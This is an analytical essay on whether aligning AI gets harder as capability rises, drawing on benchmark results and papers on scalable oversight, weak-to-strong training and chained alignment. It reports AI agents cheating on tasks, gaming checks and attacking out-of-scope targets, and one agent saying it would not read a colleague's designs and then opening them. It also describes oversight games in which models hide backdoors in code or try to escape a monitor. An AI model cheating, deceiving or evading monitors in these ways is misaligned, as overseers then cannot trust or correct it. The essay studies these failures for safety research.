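In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These are all strong, recent models, and their capabilities seem far too similar to explain an almost eightyfold difference in cheating. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan thinks models often learn to cheat in training, when they are rewarded for passing a check whether or not they did the task.

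Other tests find a similar spread. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents difficult assignments and left clues to a way of cheating, such as a log file showing where a colleague had saved a solution. Nine agents had overall cheating scores ranging from 11.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 77.9% (Grok 4.7). *BAITBENCH* (2026) put optional shortcuts into machine-learning tasks, and seven agents cheated at rates between 20.8% and 76.1%.

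Phan and colleagues also compared recent agents with two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found fewer of the clues and acted on a smaller share of those they found. These two effects multiply. For example, if an older model found 50% of the clues and acted on 40% of those, it would cheat in 20% of tasks, while a newer one that found 90% and acted on 80% would cheat in 72%. If the argument from new options is right, a more capable model will find more clues, but that doesn't by itself explain why it would act on more of those it finds. The low rate for Opus 5.5 suggests that training can greatly affect how often a model acts on them.

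Phan and colleagues point out that a low score on CheatBench means only that an agent didn't take the shortcuts the benchmark's designers had planted. Designers can plant only the shortcuts they have thought of, so tests like this are poor at revealing new kinds of failure.

Some of AISI's other results seem to fit the power view better. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, AISI tested whether models would attack targets outside their authorised scope. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Yet OpenAI found that Astra drew only about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. A newer model can therefore behave better in ordinary work and still be more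 likely to do something extreme. But the attacks became much rarer when the researchers stated that anything not listed was out of scope, so clearer instructions might prevent many of them.

Newer models are also becoming harder to oversee, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

### Whether a peer could see the failures coming

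Defenders of the gap view have a good reply to the argument from new options. In most of these cases, the aligners were humans, or rewards that humans had written, and the targets found options that the humans had missed. A peer of the target has the same options and can work them out in advance. An aligner that could itself break into the ratings database would know to test the assistant with a fake database, and might then discover that w was 0.01 and not zero.

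This would probably prevent many of the failures that surprise humans. But an aligner can have the same option as another mind without knowing how that mind will use it. CheatBench planted every clue, so where each one led was known in advance, but it still took tests to find out that one agent would score 11% and another 78%.

Even an agent's stated intention can be a poor guide to what it will do. In one CheatBench task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein to show a manager what it could do. It wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, because using them would misrepresent its abilities, and then opened the file in its next action. A peer with identical abilities couldn't have predicted this from those abilities alone. It would have needed to understand Claude's motives, which is the problem it was trying to solve.

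A peer may not know all the options in time either. People 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours, but they couldn't have foreseen the contraceptive pill, let alone how their descendants would use it. Similarly, an aligner can't foresee options that depend on later discoveries, even if it is as intelligent as its target. Some of the options it does foresee will be too dangerous to test.

How a peer's position changes with capability depends on how many options it overlooks. Suppose there are N ways around a safeguard, and that the target and the aligner each have a probability p of finding any one of them, independently of each other. On average, the number that the target finds and the aligner misses is

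N × p × (1 − p)

Suppose alignment can fail in N ways, and the AI and its aligner each independently find a share p of them. If N is 1,000 and p is 90%, the AI finds 90 ways that the aligner misses. If both become more capable, p should rise, but N may rise too, because they can now carry out plans that used to be beyond them. If N rises to 10,000 and p to 95%, the AI finds 475 ways that the aligner misses. To keep that number at about 90, each would have to find just over 99% of the ways. The view that difficulty depends on the capability gap holds only if p rises fast enough to offset the growth in N, and nobody has measured either for a superintelligence.

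Two minds that think alike would do better than this formula suggests, because they would tend to find and overlook the same plans. An exact copy of the target might miss almost nothing that the target finds, but it might also share the target's flaws.

An aligner doesn't have to foresee every option if it can give the target a reliable general disposition. Parents who teach a child not to steal don't list everything the child might be able to take. But the child may learn only not to steal sweets while someone is watching. A superintelligent aligner might understand minds well enough to tell which lesson the target has learned, and new options would then be much less dangerous. If it couldn't, it would be in the same position as the makers of the ratings assistant, who saw only honest answers until the assistant could access the database.

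## Measuring the effect of the gap and of the level separately

Researchers can have one AI model oversee another and choose how capable each one is, but nobody can yet measure how two superintelligences would fare against each other.

A rough test needs only three pairings of overseer and model. Suppose a weak overseer stops a weak model from misbehaving 60% of the time, but stops a strong model only 30% of the time. That drop is consistent with both views, since the gap and the model's power have both grown. Pairing a strong overseer with the strong model helps separate them. If the strong overseer succeeds 60% of the time, only the gap matters. A lower rate supports the power view, and a higher one means oversight gets easier as both sides improve.

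### Scoring both sides of a game

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger version of this test. It models oversight as games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it, with about 15 language models playing both roles against one another.

From the results they gave each model two Elo scores per game, because a model may be good at spotting lies and bad at telling them. If E_G is the overseer's score in its role and E_H is the opponent's score in its own, the overseer wins with probability

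p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

Fitting scores to all the pairings uses far more data than looking only at models playing against themselves, which would be simpler because those are exact peers. In one of the games each pair met only 50 times, so if the true win rate were 50%, the observed rate could easily fall anywhere between 36% and 64%.

Engels and colleagues then compared these role scores with each model's general capability, g. For g they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. They expected each role score to follow a line with a floor and a ceiling:

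- below some capability g₁, the score stays at its floor
- between g₁ and g₂, it rises by m points for every point of g
- above g₂, it stays at its ceiling

A toddler who can't make legal chess moves is at the floor, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses are at the ceiling, where extra intelligence doesn't help. Between these limits, if the slope m is 0.5, a model with 100 more points of general capability is 50 points better in the role.

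They first checked this shape on a counting game. Two players take turns counting upwards, saying one to four numbers each turn, and whoever says "21" wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' scores showed a floor, a rise and a ceiling. The fit was worse among the weaker models, perhaps because Arena ratings measure what people like as well as how capable a model is.

### What the slopes decide

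The difference between the two views comes down to a comparison of two slopes. Engels and colleagues don't put it this way, but it follows from their model in a few lines. Suppose the overseer has capability g and the target has g + d, so that d is the capability gap. As long as neither is at a floor or a ceiling, their scores are

E_G = b_G + m_G × g

E_H = b_H + m_H × (g + d)

where b_G and b_H are the intercepts of the two lines. Subtracting one from the other gives the target's advantage:

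E_H − E_G = (b_H − b_G) + m_H × d + (m_H − m_G) × g

The first term is a fixed advantage that the game's rules give one side, the second is the effect of the gap, and the third is the effect of level. If the slopes are equal, the third term is zero and only the gap matters, as in the gap view. As both sides improve, oversight gets harder if m_H is larger and easier if m_G is larger.

Consider an overseer and a target that are peers with even odds, and that both gain 400 points. If m_H exceeds m_G by 0.5, the target gains a 200-point advantage and the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. If m_G is larger by 0.5, that chance rises to 76%. A difference of only 0.05 would move it to about 47% or 53%, which for most purposes is close enough to the 50% that the gap view predicts.

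Unequal slopes also change how fast an overseer has to improve. With m_H = 1 and m_G = 0.5, an overseer needs to gain 800 points for every 400 its target gains to keep the same odds. If the two remained equally capable as they improved, the overseer's odds would steadily fall.

Stretching the capability scale wouldn't change which slope is steeper, because it multiplies both slopes by the same factor. Random errors in the Arena ratings wouldn't change this either, because they flatten both fitted lines in the same proportion.

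In the model used by Engels and colleagues, the success of oversight depends on the capability gap alone only if the two slopes are equal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes their study as measuring oversight as a function of the gap, which is a natural summary because their headline figures, for chains of overseers, are for a gap of 400 points.

### Four oversight games

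The first of the four games is Mafia, a party game in which one player is secretly a killer and the other five, the overseers, try to identify the killer. In Debate, the overseer judges an argument between two models. In Backdoor Code, a model hides a flaw in a working program and the overseer reviews the code. In Wargames, a story about a fictional AI company, one model plays an AI trying to escape and another plays the monitor that has to contain it. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates the story and decides what happens.

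| Game | What happens as general capability rises | Oversight between peers |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both roles improve, the overseers faster | Gets easier |
| Debate | The judge improves, the debaters' score stays flat | Gets easier |
| Backdoor Code | Both roles improve, the overseen model faster | Gets harder |
| Wargames | The overseer improves, the overseen model barely or more slowly | Gets easier |

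Results from three of the four games therefore suggest that difficulty falls as both sides improve, the possibility that gets the least attention. Only Backdoor Code fits the power view. Engels and colleagues plot the slopes but don't give their values, so the directions are clearer than the sizes.

The result for Debate is weaker than it looks. The overseen side includes both debaters, one of whom argues for the truth. When both become more persuasive, their improvements largely cancel out, so a flat line is expected. A single persuasive model might still have more success with the judge than an unpersuasive one. The result also varied with the questions. The line in the table comes from questions about common misconceptions, and two other sets gave similar results, but on a set of yes-or-no questions the judges barely improved either.

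The result for Backdoor Code also supports the power view less than it seems to. To win, the overseen model had to write a program that passed its tests, went wrong on one chosen input, and didn't make the overseer suspicious. More capable models were better at making the program work as intended, but the flaws in their working programs were no harder to spot. Suppose the chance of producing such a program rises from 20% to 80%, while the chance that the overseer misses the flaw stays at 40%. The model's success rate then rises steeply, from 8% to 32%, but it can't exceed 40% unless the model gets better at hiding the flaw. The game also strongly favoured the overseers, since even the strongest models didn't win significantly more than half of their games against the weakest overseers.

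The paper finds that the escaping AI's score in Wargames stayed mostly flat as models got stronger, while the researchers' own online summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, says it rose more slowly than the monitor's. Engels and colleagues suggest that stronger models used much the same strategies as weaker ones, which would explain why they didn't escape more often. The narrator may also have contributed, because the same model narrated every game and a plan too clever for it to follow would probably have failed in the story.

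### Where the lines bend

These slopes apply only between the floor and the ceiling. Once both sides have reached their ceilings, neither the gap nor the level matters, and the rules determine who wins. The first player can always win the counting game by saying "1" and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21, however intelligent the second player is. Good oversight would put the target in the second player's position, as the interactive proof about two networks did with a lying prover.

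The more worrying case is the overseer reaching its ceiling first. Suppose the overseer's slope is 1, the target's is 0.8, the odds are even when both have a general capability of 1,500, and the overseer can't improve at its role beyond that point. The overseer would win 39% of games against a peer at 1,100 and 50% at 1,500. A researcher who saw this rise might predict 61% at 1,900, but the actual figure would be 14%. If the target reached its ceiling first, the prediction would be too low.

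The models Engels and colleagues tested had ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, a range of 274 points, so even the 400-point rise in the example above is an extrapolation. Over 274 points, a slope difference of 0.5 would move the odds from 50% to 31%. The top model was a version of GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the agents in CheatBench, so repeating the games with current models would usefully test whether the lines stay straight. Those games still wouldn't include an overseer more capable than humans.

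The models also misbehaved only because the researchers had told them to. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. They would have preferred to train models to deceive, but they couldn't retrain the many that were proprietary. Training might make m_H steeper, and it might do the same for m_G, since nobody had trained the overseers for their role either.

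A win rate also doesn't measure how reliable the overseer needs to be. If acceptable failures fall from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the overseer needs odds about 1,000 times better, so its lead in the game must grow by 1,200 points. If the overseer's slope is 0.5 higher, both sides would have to gain 2,400 points of general capability to produce that increase. If the required reliability rose faster than that, alignment would get harder as capability levels rose, even though each game was getting easier for the overseer to win.

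### Debate with a weaker judge

Other debate experiments kept the judge the same and changed the debaters. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. With debate, AI judges answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 48% without any help, and human judges answered 88% correctly, compared with 60%.

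They also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result, whereas more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. So the method of oversight can affect whether a stronger target is harder for the same judge to oversee.

Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weak AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but it reliably beat letting the judge answer alone only where the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Elsewhere the results were mixed. A superintelligence judging another that is equally capable and equally well informed might therefore learn little from a debate.

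Another problem is that human judges expect a capable AI to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions and let them talk to a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of the questions correctly. The participants knew that the model was right most of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers, which helped them when the model was wrong but gave them no advantage overall. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

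Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with an AI had done better than either the people or the AI alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. Many participants may have answered when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't, which would make the experiment weaker evidence than it seemed that people can oversee a more knowledgeable system by questioning it.

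That strategy can look a lot like successful oversight. Suppose people know 30% of the answers and accept the model's answer to the rest, of which 75% are correct. Their combined accuracy is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5%

This is better than the model's 75%, even though nobody has evaluated any arguments. If the people know only 5% of the answers, the figure falls to about 76%. Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. The advantage comes from knowledge that the overseer has and the target lacks, and a single number for the capability gap can't represent it.

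### When equals make the same mistakes

An equally capable overseer might have very little such knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how much language models' mistakes overlap, after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. (Two models that are both right 95% of the time will agree on most questions whether or not they think alike.) More capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

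The trend matters because an overseer can't correct an error that it shares. Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, and an equally capable overseer shares 30% of those errors and catches the rest. Then 6% of all answers are undetected mistakes. Now suppose both improve until they get only 5% wrong, but they share 80% of their errors. Then 4% of all answers are undetected mistakes. The total fell because the model makes fewer mistakes, but the overseer became much less useful, since it now catches only 20% of the errors instead of 70%.

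Elo scores don't capture this effect, because two overseers with the same rating count as equally good even if one is an exact copy of the target and the other is a model from another company with a different history. If models' errors keep converging, peers will do worse as overseers than the slopes of Engels and colleagues predict.

The trend might not continue up to superintelligence, because current models learn from much the same text and two superintelligences might not. Some of the similarity may also come from errors in the tests' answer keys, which can make good models that agree on the right answer appear to share a mistake. The measurements concern factual and reasoning questions, so they don't directly show whether two capable models would share a flaw in their goals. An aligner could still reduce the danger by choosing overseers that make different mistakes, even if they were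 slightly less capable.

### Training a strong model on weaker labels

Shared errors matter for training as well, since a model that learns from an overseer's judgements might copy its mistakes. Burns and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a strong model on answers from a weaker one and found that the strong student often outperformed its teacher. To measure how well this worked, they calculated how much of the performance gap the student had closed:

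share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap.

On ordinary language tasks, a GPT-4-level student trained by a GPT-2-level teacher recovered a substantial share of the gap between the teacher's score and the student's ceiling. On the task closest to alignment, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Making the student larger with the same teacher tended to increase the share recovered on language tasks but reduce it on chess puzzles. This measure can't determine what happens between peers, because the student's ceiling is then roughly equal to the teacher's score and the formula divides by almost zero.

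Theorists have since worked out why the student can win. Their main result has the form

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

where the misfit measures how far the student's answers differ from the teacher's, and ε is a remainder. If the teacher's error is 10, the misfit 4 and ε 1, the student's error is at most 7. If ε is 6, the limit is 12 and the student may be worse than its teacher.

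The student gains by failing to match the answers it learns from. Suppose the teacher has two independent errors, one of size 3 and one of size 4, so that its squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. If the student can represent only the first error, it copies that one and drops the second. Its squared error is then 9, and the misfit is 16, the square of the error it did not copy.

Early versions of the inequality assumed that the average of any two models the student could become is also a model it could become, which isn't true of most neural networks. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) removed this condition and derived a formula for ε, which is zero when the student's answers match the average of all the teachers that could have produced that student. Averaging removes the quirks of any particular teacher. In a simple regression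 model, they proved that making the student large enough drives ε to zero while the misfit stays positive, so the student is sure to outperform its teacher.

In that setting, a larger gap makes the aligner more successful. This goes against the assumption, common to both views, that a stronger target is harder for the same aligner to align. But the student just fits the labels as well as it can. A target with its own goals might learn which mistakes its teacher makes and exploit them.

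The teacher's accuracy is also a poor guide to its usefulness. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two cases in which the teachers have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does well when the teachers' largest errors are ones it can't represent. This fits Goel and colleagues' further finding that students gained more from teachers whose knowledge complemented their own.

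Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data can't always reveal whether training on a teacher's answers will help. In one of their examples, the same teacher improves the student's error by 3 relative to its own in one world and worsens it by 1 in another, and no one could tell the two worlds apart without correct labels. A few correct labels can be enough, so even a superintelligent aligner would benefit from having some answers it could be sure of.

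*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) offers the most relevant theory for peers. Its teacher and student are the same kind of linear model and learn by the same rule, so neither has an advantage. The student can still beat the teacher, but only if it learns from the right number of the teacher's answers. With too few, it doesn't learn enough, and with too many, it copies the teacher's errors. The right number can fall in one range or in two separate ranges, depending on the noise and the structure of the data.

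Zeinalpour and Najafi also considered a student with more capacity than its teacher. In some conditions, more of the teacher's answers eventually hurt this student too. In others, the student could outperform the teacher only if it was large enough, and more answers then helped. They cite some evidence of the same harm in real language models. In a large study by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), students eventually lost their advantage over the teacher as they were given more of its answers, even when they had much more capacity than the teacher.

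## Whether a chain of small steps keeps each step equally hard

Most of these experiments pair one overseer with one target. Many plans for superintelligence rely on a long series of such pairings, in which each AI aligns a successor slightly more capable than itself. If only the capability gap matters, and every gap in the series is small, the last step should be no harder than the first.

### Clymer's chain

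Josh Clymer makes this argument in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, his 2025 reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. His chain starts with AIs about as capable as the people who built them. Developers could run the equivalent of 10,000 excellent researchers at ten times human speed, and these AIs might first build a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust. The developers had just done something very similar, so the same method might work again. The AIs would train the successor to follow instructions on difficult tasks and rely on it to keep following them when it has more freedom. The successor would then do the same for the next AI.

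No AI in the chain has to align one far more capable than itself. Clymer concludes that the problem each generation faces "does not obviously become much harder as capabilities improve". He anticipates the objection that dividing one large leap into small steps only hides the difficulty. He answers that more capable AIs produce work that is harder to evaluate, but can also supply more labour for evaluating it.

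Clymer suggests two ways an AI could train a successor to do things the AI can't do itself. In Clymer's example, people can trust the AI with research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, and the successor has to learn 24-month tasks. Many copies of the AI could work together to score a single attempt. The AI could also set problems whose answers it already has, for example by collecting old forecasting questions and withholding the outcomes from the successor. It could then mark the successor's answers even if the successor became a much better forecaster.

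The first AIs would only need to follow instructions reliably on research tasks like those in their training, not pass the god emperor test. Clymer hopes that each generation would then make the next one follow instructions in a wider range of situations. He calls this a "basin of instruction following", because an AI that starts anywhere inside it should move towards better alignment.

Steps of the same size s are equally hard only if the difficulty D(a, a + s) stays the same as a rises, which is what the gap view claims. Clymer's argument assumes the gap view or something close to it, so it is not evidence for that view.

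His main reason for the assumption is the point about labour, which depends on how fast oversight labour and the work of checking a successor each grow. Nobody has measured either rate. Suppose each generation has ten times as much labour for oversight as the last. If the work of checking a successor also grows tenfold, every generation can check everything. If it grows twentyfold, the share each generation can check halves each time, falling to an eighth after three generations.

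### Losses along the way

The most detailed reply came from Matthew Graves, who posts as Vaniver. Graves, in *User:Vaniver*, his profile on the forum's old wiki, describes himself as a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works. Clymer had argued that whether a superintelligence is aligned reduces to whether the slightly weaker one that trained it was aligned, and so on down the chain. Graves answered that it reduces "with some loss". If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, its chance of surviving 20 steps is

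0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

In general, if f₁ is the chance of failure at the first step, f₂ at the second, and so on, the chance that all n steps succeed is

(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

The result depends heavily on how f changes. All three chains below start with a 2% chance of failure.

| Chance of failure at each step | What it matches | At the 20th step | All 20 steps succeed | All 40 steps succeed |
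|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Gap view | 2% | 67% | 45% |
| Grows by a tenth each time | Power view | 12% | 30% | Almost never |
| Halves each time | Self-correcting alignment | 1 in 26 million | 96% | 96% |

Even if the gap view is right and every step is equally hard, a chain like this fails a third of the time, so each step may still be too hard. A 99% chance of getting through 20 steps would require a failure rate of about 1 in 2,000 per step.

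The chance that the first three steps all succeed is between 93% and 97% in all three cases, so people who had watched three generations succeed would have almost no evidence about which kind of chain they were in or how the next seventeen would go.

### Different problems at different levels

Graves doubts that the steps would resemble each other at all, because he thinks different levels of capability bring categorically different problems. Language models today sometimes hallucinate, making up a plausible answer when they lack the real one. Researchers might fix this by tracking a model's internal estimate of whether it has the answer. The improved model would be a somewhat better overseer, but Graves doubts that it would be much better at solving the next problem, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Similarly, an AI with long practice at stopping chatbots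 from offending their users has had no practice at stopping a drug-design system from producing harmful medicines.

Graves accuses optimists of relying on two incompatible views of alignment. If alignment had a simple core, an AI that possessed it could grow more intelligent and stay aligned. But most people who trust in small steps expect alignment to appear gradually, as overseers remove one kind of misbehaviour after another. Alignment would then consist of experience with thousands of special cases. Graves asks how much keeping honest accounts would teach an AI about delivering a Dyson sphere (a vast structure that captures a star's energy) without seizing control of everything else.

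Splitting a leap that is too large into smaller ones works only if behaviour changes smoothly with capability, and it doesn't always. The traffic agents that stopped cars on the ramp began doing so abruptly at a certain size. Training more agents of intermediate sizes would have located the jump more precisely but would not have made it smaller.

Graves also compares the chain to computer security, which he thinks is a constant battle because some people repair systems while others add features that give attackers more to work with. The number of security holes might fall towards zero if fixing them made programmers better at fixing later ones, but he thinks new features keep adding holes. If programmers fix half of a program's holes each year and new features add 50, the number settles at 100. Fixing 90% a year would still leave about 56.

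This is a good reason to doubt that a chain would correct all its own errors. It is weaker evidence for the power view, because a constant 100 holes, while programs and programmers both improve, is closer to what the gap view predicts. The number of holes also depends on how much effort companies choose to spend. Programmers can write small programs with proofs of correctness, but most companies don't think most software is worth the effort. They can tolerate a hundred holes because each usually does limited damage, whereas a single hole might cause a chain leading to superintelligence to fail.

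### Whether any AI could start the chain

Yudkowsky and Soares think the plan fails before the first step. In a passage from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Clymer quotes, they argue that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve the alignment problem and would say so if it were honest. An AI that could solve it would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and nobody could trust such an AI before solving alignment.

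The objection is that the lowest level of capability at which an AI can do the job is above the highest level at which people can make an AI trustworthy. Clymer replies that the job is smaller than its proponents suppose, because people don't need an AI that outperforms every genius, only agents they can trust with one-year research tasks. Thousands of these agents together might be smarter than any genius, but he asks whether a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over.

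They probably wouldn't, if the original is trustworthy. But running more copies doesn't reduce the risk that it isn't. If there is a 5% chance that the original is secretly misaligned, there is about a 5% chance that all thousand copies are, and a thousand misaligned researchers working together could do far more damage than one. Their combined power would have grown even though no copy had become more capable.

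Clymer accepts that early AIs might scheme against their developers, but says nobody is entitled to be confident that they will. Another commenter objects that an agent able to do a year of valuable research would probably be a general reasoner that could ask itself why it was doing the work and what would happen if it took power. Graves adds that Claude was still cheating on one-hour programming tasks at the time. Software can catch some of that cheating, but there is no automatic check for whether alignment research makes the next AI safer. He also warns against mistaking systems that aren't yet dangerous for aligned ones.

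This dispute is about humans aligning the first AI, so settling it wouldn't show whether later steps get harder. But even if every AI in the chain passed on its goals perfectly, the later AIs would have the first AI's goals, good or bad.

### How many steps to take

Engels and colleagues calculated how well a chain would work if every step were one of their four oversight games. They call the process nested scalable oversight. Let Δ be the distance in general capability between the first overseer and the final target, and n the number of steps. The first overseer faces a target Δ/n points above it. If the overseer wins, that target becomes the next overseer and faces a new target another Δ/n points up. Every overseer has to win, so the chance of success is

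P(n) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p comes from the two players' Elo scores. Engels and colleagues tried every n from 1 to 20 and kept the best.

Taking more steps makes each one shorter and easier, but it also adds another chance to fail. Whether more steps help depends on how often an overseer beats an equally capable opponent. Suppose that in some game overseers beat their equals 99% of the time, an advantage of 800 points, and that each point of general capability adds one point of skill in both roles. If the final target is 800 points above the first overseer, the chance that every step succeeds is 50% with one step, 83% with two, and 88% with five. It falls to 78% with twenty, because even a very short step carries the 1% risk of losing to an equal.

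Engels and colleagues proved that when the game strongly favours overseers and both slopes are 1, the best number of steps approaches

n = Δ × ln 10 / 400

which is 4.6 in this example. They also proved that a single step is best when peers have even odds. Over a distance of 400 points, one step would then succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. So a chain helps only if overseers already have an advantage over their equals.

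For a final target 400 points above the first overseer, using the best number of steps in each game, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by picking sides at random. As the distance grew, the best number of steps rose in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, where stronger targets gain an advantage over their peers, two steps were best over a middle range of distances and one step was best at larger distances.

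The chances of success generally fell as the final target became more capable. The first overseer's capability was fixed, so the total gap grew too, and the drop doesn't by itself support the power view. Testing the effect of absolute capability would require comparing chains that span the same gap at different levels, such as 1,100 to 1,500 and 1,500 to 1,900. The slopes that Engels and colleagues measured suggest that the higher chain would do better in three of the four games, if the trends stay linear over that range.

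The researchers ran only single steps and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. They note that errors at one step of a real chain could make errors at the next more or less likely. The formula also assumes that any target that loses its game can be trusted to oversee the next target. But when villagers in Mafia identify the killer, they detect its lying without making it honest.

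Developers might also have to repeat the whole process. If they had a 10% chance of permanently losing control on each attempt, their chance of still being in control would fall below half by the seventh attempt.

### The cost of keeping each generation aligned

For the chance of failure to keep halving, each AI would have to make its successor better aligned than itself. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Greenblatt and Stastny, 2026) describes how this might happen once people hand almost everything over to AIs, including building successors, making the big strategic decisions, and defending against dangers such as rival AI projects. If the first of these AIs are aligned, wise and competent enough, they will make their successors more so. Greenblatt and Stastny call this condition the "Basin of Good Deference". The first AIs needn't be perfect to start inside it.

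Greenblatt and Stastny's basin requires more of an AI than Clymer's does, because an AI that sincerely followed instructions could still make a terrible decision, such as building a much more capable successor too soon. The AI also needs good judgement on questions where nobody can check the answer. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but they say it is unclear how it works and that it may be very hard to reach.

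Staying in the basin also takes effort, which they measure against the effort of making AIs more capable:

tax = (effort to keep an AI of a given capability in the basin) / (effort to reach that capability)

They call the extra work of staying in the basin the "deference-goodness tax", and they think it could be anything from negligible to ten times the work of developing the capabilities themselves. Comparing the tax across capability levels is a practical way to measure how difficulty changes. Suppose it takes 1,000 units of research to reach one level and 200 to stay in the basin there, a tax of 20%. If the next level takes 10,000 units to reach and 2,000 to stay in the basin, the total work has grown tenfold but the tax is still 20%, much as we would expect on the gap view. A tax that rose to 50% and then 200% would fit the power view.

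Greenblatt and Stastny expect the tax to become small eventually, once somebody finds methods that work at every level. They also think that extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, helps alignment research more than it helps capabilities research, and capable AIs would make thinking plentiful. But they say alignment may remain harder to advance than capabilities. Nobody has measured the tax at any level.

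A high tax is especially dangerous when a rival isn't doing the same extra work. The AIs then need a lead long enough to do that work, or a way to gain time, such as negotiating with the rival or sabotaging it. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that, given a good start, a lead of perhaps a month would give the AIs a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. A good start requires a lot, including that the first AIs aren't scheming, a problem the post mostly sets aside.

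They would hand over to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability for the job. Less capable AIs are less likely to scheme, are easier to oversee, and would find it harder to take over if something went wrong. Waiting for a faster AI would gain little. An AI working 20 times as fast as people could do a year of human research in 18 days, and one working 500 times as fast could do it in less than a day, but people would still have to spend months making the handover safe. The first AIs could also decide for themselves whether to hand over to something more capable, after far more analysis than humans have time for.

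This advice makes sense on either view, because humans are still the aligners at the moment of handover. Knowing how much extra effort the AIs have to put into alignment afterwards would help separate the views. Redwood Research's post includes a relevant guess that most of the difficulty lies in getting AIs that can safely match top experts for a month or so, and much less in extending that to a decade of work. If that is right, the first step in the chain is the riskiest.

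### Errors that nobody notices

An AI that wants to align its successor can still get the research wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, examines a chain in which Agent N and its human colleagues study Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. As with Clymer's chain, the hope is that a small capability gap between successive agents keeps each assessment within the current agent's abilities.

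Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents aren't sabotaging the work. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that human judges systematically get wrong. The decisive test of a dangerous AI is too risky to run, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results show about the dangerous AI.

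They also have to combine the evidence. Suppose an agent writes ten papers that each suggest its successor is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about 6 in a million. But if all ten rely on one theory of how AIs behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that undermines them all, the chance is at least 10%. An overall assessment that treated the errors as independent would then be far too confident, even if the uncertainty reported in each paper were correct.

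Humans make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AIs also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name from which the model being tested can work out that it is in a scheming test. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes. They can also produce more research than anyone can review carefully, and some of their arguments may be too difficult for humans to follow.

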